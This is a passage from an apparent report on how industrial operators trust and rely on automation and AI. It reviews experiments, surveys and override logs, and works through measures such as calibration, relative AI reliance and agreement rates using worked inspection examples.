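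They also report that trust tends to be stable when it has several foundations but can be fragile when it has only one. Research on personal relationships suggests that people are more likely to keep trusting someone after a lapse if they understand that person's motives than if they have only a good record to go on. It is less certain that this applies to machines, since a pump monitor has no motives. But the people who chose the monitor do have motives, and the technician may have good reason to consider them.

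*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hosawi and Stone, 2025) applies the same three headings to operators who work with AI. Machine learning makes it harder to base trust on process, though, because a technician who could follow a rule about vibration frequencies can't follow a network trained on thousands of recordings. Explanations are one attempt to give her a basis for trust. Without them, she depends more on the system's track record, which builds up slowly if pumps seldom fail, and on what other people tell her about the system.

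### Experiments in a simulated dairy

The classic experiments on how a system's record affects trust used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation on a laptop. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, cooler milk goes back to be reheated, and hotter milk is burnt and wasted. Participants try to pasteurise as much milk as they can. They can let an automatic controller run the pump or type in the flow rate themselves, and they can switch between the two at any time.

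Using this plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found a strong positive correlation between trust and use. People used the automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also watched the automation less closely the more they trusted it. This makes sense when the automation is reliable, but a person who trusts a failing controller is likely to be looking elsewhere when it fails.

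In 1992, Lee and Moray tracked how trust changed from one trial to the next. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which could be on automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

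Trust then recovered gradually. In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, John Lee (1992) found that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. Accounts of the 1992 experiment differ on how complete the recovery was. According to Jieun Lee, people could begin to regain trust while a fault continued, but trust did not return to its earlier level. People probably regain some trust in a pump that is still faulty because they learn to allow for an error that is always the same, just as the casting inspector allows for a damp morning.

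Operators who distrust an automatic controller have reason to take over only if they expect to do better by hand. John Lee therefore asked participants to rate both their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own manual control. Broadly, they used the controller when their trust was greater than their confidence, and took over when their confidence was greater.

Operators tend to use an automatic controller when they trust it more than their own skill. For example, a column operator who rates her trust in the controller at 6 out of 10 might run the column by hand if she rates her own skill at 8, but leave the controller on if she rates her skill at 4. People also differed in how readily they switched between manual and automatic control, and these individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual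 bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers.

An operator who has only watched the controller run the column since the spring has probably lost some confidence as well as some skill. If a fault then halves her trust in the controller, she may still leave it on because she trusts herself even less. Her manager could easily mistake her leaving it on for satisfaction with the AI.

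The model describes people in a simulation who were free to choose and whose bad choices wasted no real milk. Plant operators often have less freedom, and some have none, so the percentages can't show how much of their behaviour at work depends on trust.

### Which findings have held up

A repeat study did not reproduce one well-known result from the dairy research. Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop as it does between people, resting first on predictability (the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (one can rely on the machine as a whole), and finally on faith that it will handle situations nobody has seen yet. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith coming first. Researchers cited this result widely, perhaps because it fits the experience of using a new machine before knowing anything about it.

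Jieun Lee repeated the experiment from *Trust in automation. Part II* with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, more people than in the original. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The replication database FORRT lists the attempt as a failed replication. The students also used automatic control more than the original participants had, and Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s.

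The failure mostly concerns the order in which trust develops. In the newer experiments, trust still grew with experience, and people regained it after a fault once the machine had run without errors. But the faults and their type had a relatively small effect on trust in the dairy, so the sharp drops in trust seen in 1992 are not a safe guide to how far an operator's trust will fall today.

Yang and colleagues studied what raises and lowers people's trust in an automated aid. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid.

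The aid's mistakes lowered trust more than its successes raised it. A mistake lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. A success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, and a mistake lowered it slightly more when the participant had first chosen the right one, although that last difference was only marginally significant.

If inspectors react in the same way, their trust will depend partly on luck. Suppose the vision program passes two cracked castings. The inspector happens to catch one, and the other breaks in a customer's machine. The program made the same error both times, but the second will probably damage her trust more. Her trust should also grow fastest on the kinds of defect she finds hardest, where the program corrects her most often. That would be reasonable if she found out whether she or the program was right, but on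 many lines she never does.

Improving a poor system may not restore people's trust in it. A research blog post, Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Participants' trust kept falling even as the automation improved, and it never recovered. A plant that installs a half-trained vision program and improves it on the job could end up with an accurate program that its inspectors ignore. However, an inspector who works with the program for two years has far more time to revise her opinion than the participants had in 300 laboratory trials.

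### What the paper-mill operators lost

The dairy participants knew the plant only as a picture on a screen, but many industrial operators have known theirs in other ways. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) drew on long studies of what happened to some of them as their workplaces moved to computers. *Shoshana Zuboff*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page about the book, dates the fieldwork to the early 1980s, so the systems were conventional computer controls, not AI.

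Operators in pulp and paper mills had judged the process by walking around it, using what they could see, hear and touch. Computer control moved them to a room with screens. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a book review, recounts the "crisis of trust" that followed. Operators weren't sure what the symbols on the screen meant or what pressing a button did. One engineer explained that operators had to see a dash on the screen and picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk.

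Lee and See cite the same fieldwork as evidence that some operators rejected the automatic controllers and that the mills lost part of the benefit as a result. The operators who came to trust the technology did so first through trial and error, then by understanding how it worked, and finally through something like faith. This is close to the order Muir had expected and the reverse of what she and Moray found. Operators who had already worked with computer systems trusted and accepted automation more readily.

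An operator in the mills may distrust the display as well as the controller, a problem that the dairy experiments could easily miss. Switching to manual control does not solve it if she can no longer see or smell the pulp, because she must still run the process through the same display. Her confidence in her own control may then fall along with her trust in the automation, and comparing the two would poorly predict what she will do.

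A casting inspector can check an AI's judgment by picking up the part, but a kiln operator would check its recommendation against the same sensor readings the AI used to calculate it. If a temperature sensor drifts, the advice and the display will agree, and both will be wrong. A plant can quite cheaply give the operator an independent source of evidence, such as a camera on the flame, a hand-held thermometer or time to walk to the kiln.

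### Trust in the people behind the machine

An operator's trust also depends on things that have little to do with the machine. Lee and See describe the influence of personality, reputation, gossip and culture. We trust engineers we have never met because we trust the training and regulation behind the job. Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

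In *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* (2021), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested how far trust depends on the organisation. They reasoned that AI is too opaque for most users to judge directly, so they look to the people around them. The researchers surveyed engineers at a large company in eastern China in April and May 2020, just after it had introduced a deep-learning system that monitors equipment such as rotating machinery. When the system raises an alarm, the engineers check the equipment and decide whether it needs further maintenance. In this respect they do an operator's job, although most have university degrees.

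Of the 206 engineers who responded, 180 gave usable answers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For each of the main predictors, the table gives an example statement and a coefficient, which shows how strongly the predictor was associated with trust in the AI when the other factors were held constant.

| Predictor | Example statement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
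| Trust in the AI's promoters | "I believe that the AI promoters will not harm my personal interests" | 0.532 |
| Management commitment | "The company strongly encourages the use of AI" | 0.192 |
| Authoritarian leadership | "My leader asks me to obey his/her instructions completely" | 0.129 |

All three associations were statistically significant. The promoters are the people who introduce the system, train its users and encourage them to use it. The coefficients are in standard deviations. On the seven-point scale, an engineer who rated the promoters about one point higher tended to rate the AI about 0.4 points higher, while one point more on authoritarian leadership went with a difference of only about 0.05 points.

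These predictors explained 45% of the variation in trust when combined with the engineers' age, gender, education, position and confidence in using AI. Age, gender, education and position alone explained about 3%. Engineers' confidence in using AI was not significantly associated with trust by itself, but it strengthened the links between trust and both management commitment and trust in the promoters.

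Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the system performed or how accurate the engineers thought it was, so their results don't show that trust is mainly about people. The engineers had little evidence of how well the system worked because the company had only just introduced it. Participants in the dairy experiments had a pump to judge but no manager who had committed a budget to it, so those experiments couldn't test how managers influence trust. Li and colleagues expect users' own experience to matter more as it accumulates. That seems likely, but testing it would require surveying the same engineers over a year or two.

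It is uncertain whether trust in the person promoting the AI leads engineers to trust the AI, or whether being impressed by the AI improves their opinion of its promoter. Each engineer also answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on everything. Li and colleagues found little sign of this problem using a standard check, but that check usually detects only severe cases.

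### Trust or compliance

The link with authoritarian leadership raises a more basic doubt about whether the survey measured trust at all. Another statement on the leadership scale is that the leader severely punishes people who don't follow the rules. An engineer with such a leader might well say he trusts the company's new AI, whatever he thinks of it. The company's technical management department also helped distribute the survey, which may have made the engineers more careful in their answers.

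Li and colleagues partly concede this. They had expected confidence in using AI to strengthen the link with authoritarian leadership too, but it didn't. They suggest that a leader may tell people to trust the system, and subordinates then "will always express trust in AI" whatever benefits or difficulties they see in it. That would be obedience rather than trust as Lee and See define it.

One of the three statements used to measure trust is ambiguous in the same way. Engineers rated whether they would "seriously consider" the AI's diagnosis. A conscientious engineer who thought the system was useless could still agree, because their job was to check the equipment after an alarm. The other two statements were directly about whether engineers could trust the system and its diagnoses.

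Compliance doesn't explain everything, however. Trust in the promoters had by far the strongest of the three associations, and authoritarian leadership had the weakest. Engineers rated statements about whether the promoters are competent, put the company's interests first, work hard for the project and won't harm them. An engineer could have good reasons to agree with these statements, which would give him some grounds for believing in a system he can't yet judge. The survey probably measured a mixture of trust and compliance, and the answers alone can't show how much of each.

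The engineers' behavior when the AI raises no alarm would reveal more. After an alarm, both a trusting engineer and an obedient one will check the machine. Without one, the trusting engineer may start to skip some of his own rounds, while the obedient one keeps listening to the bearings because he doesn't believe that no alarm means no fault. This is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that people monitor automation less when they trust it. The plant could compare inspection rounds before and after the launch, but it would have to rule out that any drop came from a cut in the time allowed for them.

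Li and colleagues conclude that groups with an authoritarian culture have an advantage in using AI. That may be true if the aim is quick adoption, but it is a poor conclusion for oversight, because an engineer who hides his doubts to please his leader may also keep quiet about a missed fault. Li and colleagues warn that the result may not apply in more individualistic cultures, and that a single company is too narrow a basis for general claims.

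Their advice to choose promoters carefully is sounder, but it also carries a risk, because a likeable, well-informed promoter can raise trust in a system without making it more accurate. A promoter who tells engineers which faults the system tends to miss would probably win it less trust at first, but the engineers would have been warned when it missed one.

### A comparison from ships

Ships' officers work under a similar arrangement. An AI may advise them on how to avoid a collision, but they remain responsible for the ship. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these 66 were captains or officers of the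 watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

Participants looked at still images of two encounters at sea, one straightforward and one crowded with other vessels. They first said what they would do, then saw the same situation with advice from a "maritime assistant". The researchers had mocked up the assistant, and its advice was always correct.

On a five-point scale, participants typically disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median 2) but were neutral about positive statements of trust (median 3). Trust was about the same in both encounters. Older and more experienced seafarers didn't trust the assistant significantly less than others, although with 66 people the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Participants mostly said the advice hadn't changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own judgments were generally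 correct.

The petrochemical engineers were more positive, with an average of about 5.5 out of 7 for trust in their system. The gap is consistent with some engineers answering to please their employer, since the seafarers answered anonymously and had no manager who wanted a particular answer. But it is weak evidence of this, because the two surveys used different questions in different countries, and the seafarers were judging a few pictures of a system that none of them had used.

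The seafarers' written comments are more informative than their scores. They valued the assistant for saving time and helping them build a picture of the traffic, and some thought it would give young officers confidence. Their worries were mostly about its inputs and its effect on officers. Faulty sensors or a jammed GPS signal could give it wrong information. One participant feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own.

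These seafarers could trust the assistant's advice and still distrust the arrangement, because they expected other people to trust the assistant too much. A questionnaire that covers only trust in the machine would miss this. A larger study of bridge officers by Aalberg and Kongsvik (2026) is broadly consistent with this finding. According to the wiki article *Trust in Automation*, they analysed 1,009 free-text answers and identified twelve conditions that officers considered necessary for introducing automation safely. These included human control, competence and governance, as well as reliable technology.

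Factory workers may draw the same distinction. Some apprentices in Moencks and colleagues' study wanted to work problems out for themselves, and more accurate advice would not have satisfied them. Operators who say they don't trust a new system may mean its output, the sensors behind it, the people who brought it in or its effect on the next generation of operators. Managers should find out which, since retraining the model would help with only the first.

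## Measuring whether operators rely on AI when they should

Knowing how much operators trust an AI may not reveal whether they follow it when they should. An inspector's trust in a vision program can be about right on average even though she overrules it on the wrong castings. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by comparing what people did with what was correct. The two measures often give different results.

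### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches what a system can do. One of them, calibration, is the overall match, which can be off in either direction. If a vision program is right on 80% of castings and the inspector expects it to be right on nearly all of them, she overtrusts it. If she expects it to be right on half, Lee and See call this distrust, even if she has nothing against the program.

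Resolution is how finely an operator's trust separates good AI systems from poor ones. Suppose she works on three lines whose systems are right 80%, 90% and 99% of the time, and she expects about 90% from each. She is nearly right on average, but her resolution is poor because she trusts all three equally despite the large differences in their capability.

Specificity is how closely an operator's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the program to find pores but not hairline cracks. If she has high temporal specificity, her trust drops on a damp morning and recovers once she has wiped the lens. An operator with neither has a single opinion of the whole system, which won't help her choose which of the next ten castings to check.

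In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which means relying on it when one shouldn't, from disuse, which means rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers are an example of disuse. Lee and See acknowledge that the distinction is a simplification, because reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a column operator might leave the controller running but keep the steam valve below 80% herself.

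Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. Some automation researchers instead define it as the pattern of use that gives the best joint performance of person and machine. Under that definition, a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the choice between these definitions depends on the AI's errors. If the errors are random, nobody can spot them, so people should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. If the errors have a pattern, such as more mistakes on oily parts, a person can learn when to override the AI, and the two together may do better than either alone. A plant therefore needs to know something about its AI's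 errors before it can judge whether inspectors should ever override it.

### What trust questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known trust scales in 2000. They asked people how closely various words were related to trust and distrust, and used the answers to write twelve statements about a system. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, for example that the system is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded way. The other seven are mostly about whether the system is dependable and reliable and has integrity, and whether the person is confident in it.

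Some of this wording suits a colleague better than a pump monitor. A technician who has to say whether a vibration sensor is underhanded may think of the supplier, or of the manager who bought it, and the score won't show which. Another statement measures familiarity with the system rather than trust. The negative statements also come first, so they may influence the answers to the rest.

Researchers often reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all twelve, which treats a lack of suspicion as trust. This average would have made the seafarers who judged the collision-avoidance assistant look mildly trusting, because they rejected the negative statements. But they were neutral about the positive ones, so they mostly seem to have had no strong opinion yet.

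The scale largely leaves out whether operators understand the system. An operator can call a controller reliable without being able to predict what it will do next, yet Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe accounts of trust in which the first stage is a mental model accurate enough to make that prediction.

The scale's most serious limitation for oversight is that its scores can't be compared with the system's performance. For example, there is no way to tell whether 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust in a program that is right 95% of the time. A plant could instead ask inspectors how many of the next 100 castings with suspected pores the program will get right, then count how many it does. It could repeat the question for cracks and for damp mornings. Comparing the estimates with the counts would show calibration, resolution and specificity fairly directly, although it would cover only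 the inspectors' view of the program's performance and not, for example, their worries about why the plant bought it.

### Where stated trust and behaviour part

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. It concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

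In a study of office work, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. Participants had 30 minutes, and their data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to make up who had left from the same data it then used to predict departures, so the model looked very accurate but its predictions were meaningless. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model. Eleven of the models contained this error, and none of those eleven participants noticed it.

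Participants who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their work (rank correlation 0.68), but graders didn't rate that work any higher.

Ma and colleagues also compared how involved people said they were with how involved they actually were, on the same five-point scale. The 12 participants with less data-science expertise overstated their involvement by about one point on average. Seven overstated it and none understated it. One designer described a human-led way of working but sent the agent only two prompts in the whole session. The eight experts were almost exactly right on average, but only because three overstatements and five understatements nearly cancelled out.

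The participants had rated their usual work, but this task was new to most of them, so part of the gap may reflect the task rather than poor self-knowledge. Twenty people from one company are too few to estimate how common the gap is. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on an inexperienced inspector's word that she checks every part, even if she believes it.

Stated trust predicts some behaviour, such as whether people in the simulated dairy left a controller on. A general opinion of the controller is useful for that choice, but much less so for identifying the one verdict in twenty that is wrong.

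### Three inspectors and one agreement rate

Suppose a vision program sorts 1,000 castings into "pass" and "reject" and is wrong on 50 of them. Three inspectors each check all 1,000. Anna accepts every verdict. Beth overrides 50 verdicts at random, perhaps because her manager expects to see some overrides. Carla overrides the 50 that look wrong to her and is right on 40 of them.

| Inspector | Overrides | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Agreement with the AI | Final errors |
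|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Beth | 50 | about 2.5 | about 47.5 | 95% | about 95 |
| Carla | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95% | 20 |

The AI is wrong on 5% of parts, so about 5% of Beth's random overrides correct a mistake and the rest create one. She ends up with nearly five times as many errors as Carla, even though both agree with the AI on 95% of parts. An agreement rate therefore can't show whether an inspector relies on the AI appropriately or whether her trust is well calibrated.

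Anna doesn't look at any castings, but she makes about half as many errors as Beth. If inspectors can't tell good verdicts from bad ones, a campaign to make them more critical will make the results worse. The plant would first have to give them better light, more time or practice on known defects.

All errors also have equal weight in the table, though few customers would weigh them equally. If Carla's 40 good overrides saved oily but sound castings, and her ten bad ones passed cracked castings that the program had rejected, the plant might prefer Anna's 50 errors. A site should count false passes and false rejects separately before deciding who did well.

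Someone also has to find out which verdicts were wrong. Rechecking Carla's 50 overrides is easy, but the ten errors she missed are scattered among the 950 verdicts she accepted. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about one error, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. The plant would have to recheck several hundred parts, or mix in castings with known faults.

### What the person would have done alone

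Counting right and wrong overrides doesn't show whether the AI changed the operator's decision. When Carla accepts a correct verdict, the AI may have prevented a mistake or only confirmed what she could already see. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The method comes from research on human advisers, where psychologists call it a judge–advisor system.

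When there are two possible answers, each part falls into one of eight cases. The next table shows these cases for Carla, using invented first answers that fit her results. The names in the last two columns come from Raees and Papangelis, who compared how researchers classify the eight cases. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Parts | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
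|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 875 | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 65 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
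| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Left out |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the parts where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these on which she changed to the AI's answer:

RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 65 ÷ (65 + 10) = 87%

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the parts where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these on which she kept her own answer:

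RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 40 ÷ (40 + 5) = 89%

Both formulas use cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, so neither can be calculated without the person's first answer. On these figures, Carla alone would have made 80 errors and the program alone 50, while together they made 20.

If Anna had started with the same first answers, her RAIR would be 100% and her RSR zero, because she switches to the program's answer whenever it contradicts hers, even when hers is correct. An inspector who ignored the program would have an RAIR of zero and an RSR of 100%. A site has to read the two figures together, since an inspector can get a perfect score on either one without thinking about the program's verdict.

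The first answer also helps a plant choose a remedy. Carla accepted ten wrong verdicts, and on five of them she gave up a correct answer to do so. Hiding the verdict until she has looked at the part might help with those. On the other five she would have been wrong anyway, so she needs better lighting or training. Schemmer and colleagues add that the difference matters ethically, because in the first case the AI led a person into an error and in the second it only failed to prevent one.

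RAIR and RSR would miss most of the damage Beth does. With the same first answers as Carla, she would score about 95% on RAIR and 5% on RSR. But about 44 of her 50 overrides would fall on parts where she and the program had agreed at first, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases because they don't regard them as a choice between oneself and the AI. A plant should therefore report final errors as well.

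Carla's 89% is also imprecise because it comes from only 45 parts. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Measuring whether people would catch the AI's mistakes becomes harder as the AI improves, because it makes fewer of them. If engineers improved the program until it made five errors per 1,000 parts, the plant would need first answers and a known truth for about 10,000 castings to collect another 45 comparable cases.

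Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide before seeing the advice. The review's list of techniques that improved reliance includes ones that make people think before accepting advice. Experiments that ask for a first answer probably overstate how appropriately operators rely on AI in ordinary work, where the AI's verdict appears as the part arrives and nobody has time to answer twice.

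Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure reliance. Ten of the studies used the traditional view and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two asked whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. On that view, the 65 parts on which the program corrected Carla count as "beneficial over-reliance", although Schemmer and colleagues would call them correct reliance. A manager who reads that a system causes over-reliance should check which definition the researchers used.

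Conditions in the 22 studies also differed greatly from those in a factory. Twenty relied on lay people or crowd workers, seven used a simulated AI, and most measured reliance in one-off sessions. An experiment that compared explanations is unusual because it counted how often Siemens factory workers followed or overrode the AI.

### When nobody can say what was right

Every measure described so far requires a correct answer, but an operator setting a kiln's temperature may have several acceptable options. The weight of advice can be calculated without a correct answer. It is how far the operator moves towards the AI's recommendation, as a fraction of the gap between her original choice and the recommendation. If she would have chosen 1,440°C, sees a recommendation of 1,460°C and settles on 1,455°C, the weight of advice is three-quarters. This measures how much the recommendation changed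 her decision, but not whether it should have.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a broader objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, using the example of a hiker at a fork in the fog who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. But that path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The usual measures would count the hiker's reliance as appropriate, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. They don't assess whether the shortest path was the right thing to ask for, or whether the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear.

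Benk and Sokol argue that measuring trust calibration makes sense only if somebody can tell whether the AI's output was correct, the standard for judging it stays the same while the person works with the AI, and everyone already knows the goals and options. They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world". In a "large-world" problem, people are still working out what they want or what could happen.

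Casting inspection is close to a small world, since a part is either cracked or sound. Maintenance is further from one, because technicians get so little feedback. Whether a technician was right to replace a bearing early also depends on whether a spare pump was available, what orders were due and when the next shutdown was planned. An operator who overrides the fuel-saving kiln program when cement is short helps the plant, but a formula based on fuel use would record the override as under-reliance.

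Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that better mathematics could solve the problem, for example by using decision theory to define the best possible reliance. They answer that this works only once someone has settled the goals. That seems right, but plants can settle some of these questions. A manager can write down the week's priorities before anyone scores an override, and a maintenance team can cut open the bearings it removes and record how worn they were. Their objection is a better reason to measure reliance selectively than to give up measuring it in a plant. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems.

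### What override logs show at work

An early large-scale study of real work used records from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages. According to slides about the study from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing time rose by 50%.

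Sun and colleagues found two explanations for the 5.8% other than distrust of the software. In what they call information deviations, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a coat will fold into a smaller box. In complexity deviations, the worker dislikes the instruction, can't carry it out exactly or chooses not to. For example, the software may calculate that six awkward items fit in a tight box, but a packer may not be able to get them in with the next order waiting.

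Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm rather than the workers' behavior. They used machine learning to predict which packages the packers would probably move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

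Because assignment was random, the 4.5% figure is good evidence that the new instructions saved time. The 50% figure is harder to interpret, since awkward orders may take longer whichever box the packer uses. The study also predates today's AI, and its software planned boxes rather than judging parts. Its main lesson for measurement still holds, which is that a company can lower its override rate without anyone trusting the software more.

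A low override rate may also reflect an order not to intervene. BloombergQuint reported that in 2019 Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. The managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. The manager who then ran the shipping department believed his team would have done better than the software, but in a log from that spring, the managers would appear to agree with it.

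Recent override data from industrial sites are hard to find, and the best-reported case from 2026 again concerns managers rather than operators. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* both relay a Business Insider report about software that Amazon was testing to decide where warehouse staff should work. According to internal messages and documents, some managers kept ignoring its recommendations and asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls.

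Their reasons varied. Some said the software overreacted to short dips in parcel numbers or took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavily built worker could clear a backlog much faster than a slight 67-year-old colleague. Other managers wanted to keep more staff in their own areas to protect productivity. IT之家 also reports that Amazon's documents mention overstaffing and hours that sites hid by editing time records. Amazon replied that the report's central premise was wrong, that the messages came from a handful of managers in a small pilot, and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

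One of the documents argued that nobody can measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it. This is partly right, because when a manager moves three people back to their old stations, no one finds out how the recommended plan would have worked. But Amazon could find out without enforcing every recommendation. It could enforce all but the unsafe ones during randomly chosen hours, let managers override them in the other hours, and compare the backlogs.

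The company also counted fewer manual changes by managers as a measure of success for 2026. This target has the same fault as the agreement rate, because it does not distinguish Beth from Carla. If a plant stopped Carla from overriding the AI, her agreement with it would rise to 100% and her errors from 20 to 50.

### Telling one kind of override from another

A log entry of "AI: reject, operator: pass" can have several causes, which call for different responses. The table lists possible ways for a site with a vision program to begin telling them apart.

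| Possible reason | Pattern to look for | What the site would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Overrides are usually right and cluster in certain conditions | A later check of the part; alloy, humidity, state of the lens |
| Habit | The same person overrides at the same rate after the program improves | Who decided; which version of the program was running |
| A target or bonus | Overrides go one way and rise when output is behind | Output against target at that moment; pay rules |
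| An instruction that is hard to carry out | Overrides follow awkward parts or missing equipment | Size and weight of the part; time and tools available |
| A different goal | The AI is right by its own standard, and overrides stop when priorities change | The plant's priorities that week |
| Distrust | Overrides rise after errors the person has seen, even on parts the program judges well | Which errors she heard about; a short trust rating for each type of defect |

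No single pattern is conclusive. Suppose an inspector normally passes 15 rejected castings an hour, and a recheck finds that 12 were sound. In the last hour before a bonus deadline she passes 30, of which 13 were sound. The extra 15 overrides saved one more sound casting and let through 14 more defective ones. She was probably chasing the bonus, but she may have been tired. The plant could check by looking at the same hour on shifts with no bonus.

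The site should keep the same records for verdicts that operators accept, because people also follow an AI out of habit, haste or obedience. At a minimum, it needs the AI's verdict and score, the operator's action, the time she had to decide, and the true state of a sample of accepted parts. For some parts, it also needs her answer before she sees the verdict, perhaps from a station that shows the verdict a few seconds late.

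The log misses any override that the casting inspector doesn't enter. A counter on each bin could detect these overrides without extra work for her, by comparing where each part went with the program's output, but it couldn't record her reasons. She could give a reason with a single tap on a short list ("oil", "lens", "doesn't fit", "other"). This would take about a second, although on a four-second cycle she may have to wait for a gap in the line. Inspectors won't report that a bonus influenced them, but they are more likely to be honest about other reasons if the plant keeps their answers out of pay reviews.

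## Whether explanations help operators judge AI output

If inspectors follow an AI's wrong verdicts and override its right ones, their plant may well ask the supplier for an AI that explains its verdicts. The plant would hope that inspectors who can see why the AI rejected a casting will know whether to believe it. In two experiments on visual inspection, people made fewer errors overall when the AI highlighted part of the image. In one of them, however, a highlight in the wrong place nearly doubled the errors.

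### What an explanation can show

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, defines an explanation as an accurate representation of the AI's decision that the person receiving it can understand. An explanation can meet this definition even if the decision is wrong.

Suppose the casting program shows "reject" and highlights a smear of oil. The explanation is accurate, because the program did react to the oil, but the verdict is wrong. The inspector can tell because the mark wipes off. If the program instead highlights a hairline crack that only the camera can detect, the explanation is just as accurate, but she sees sound-looking metal and can't tell whether the verdict is right.

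An explanation of how a model reached its output helps an operator judge the output's correctness only when she can compare the explanation with something she knows or can check herself.

### Heatmaps, importance scores and other methods

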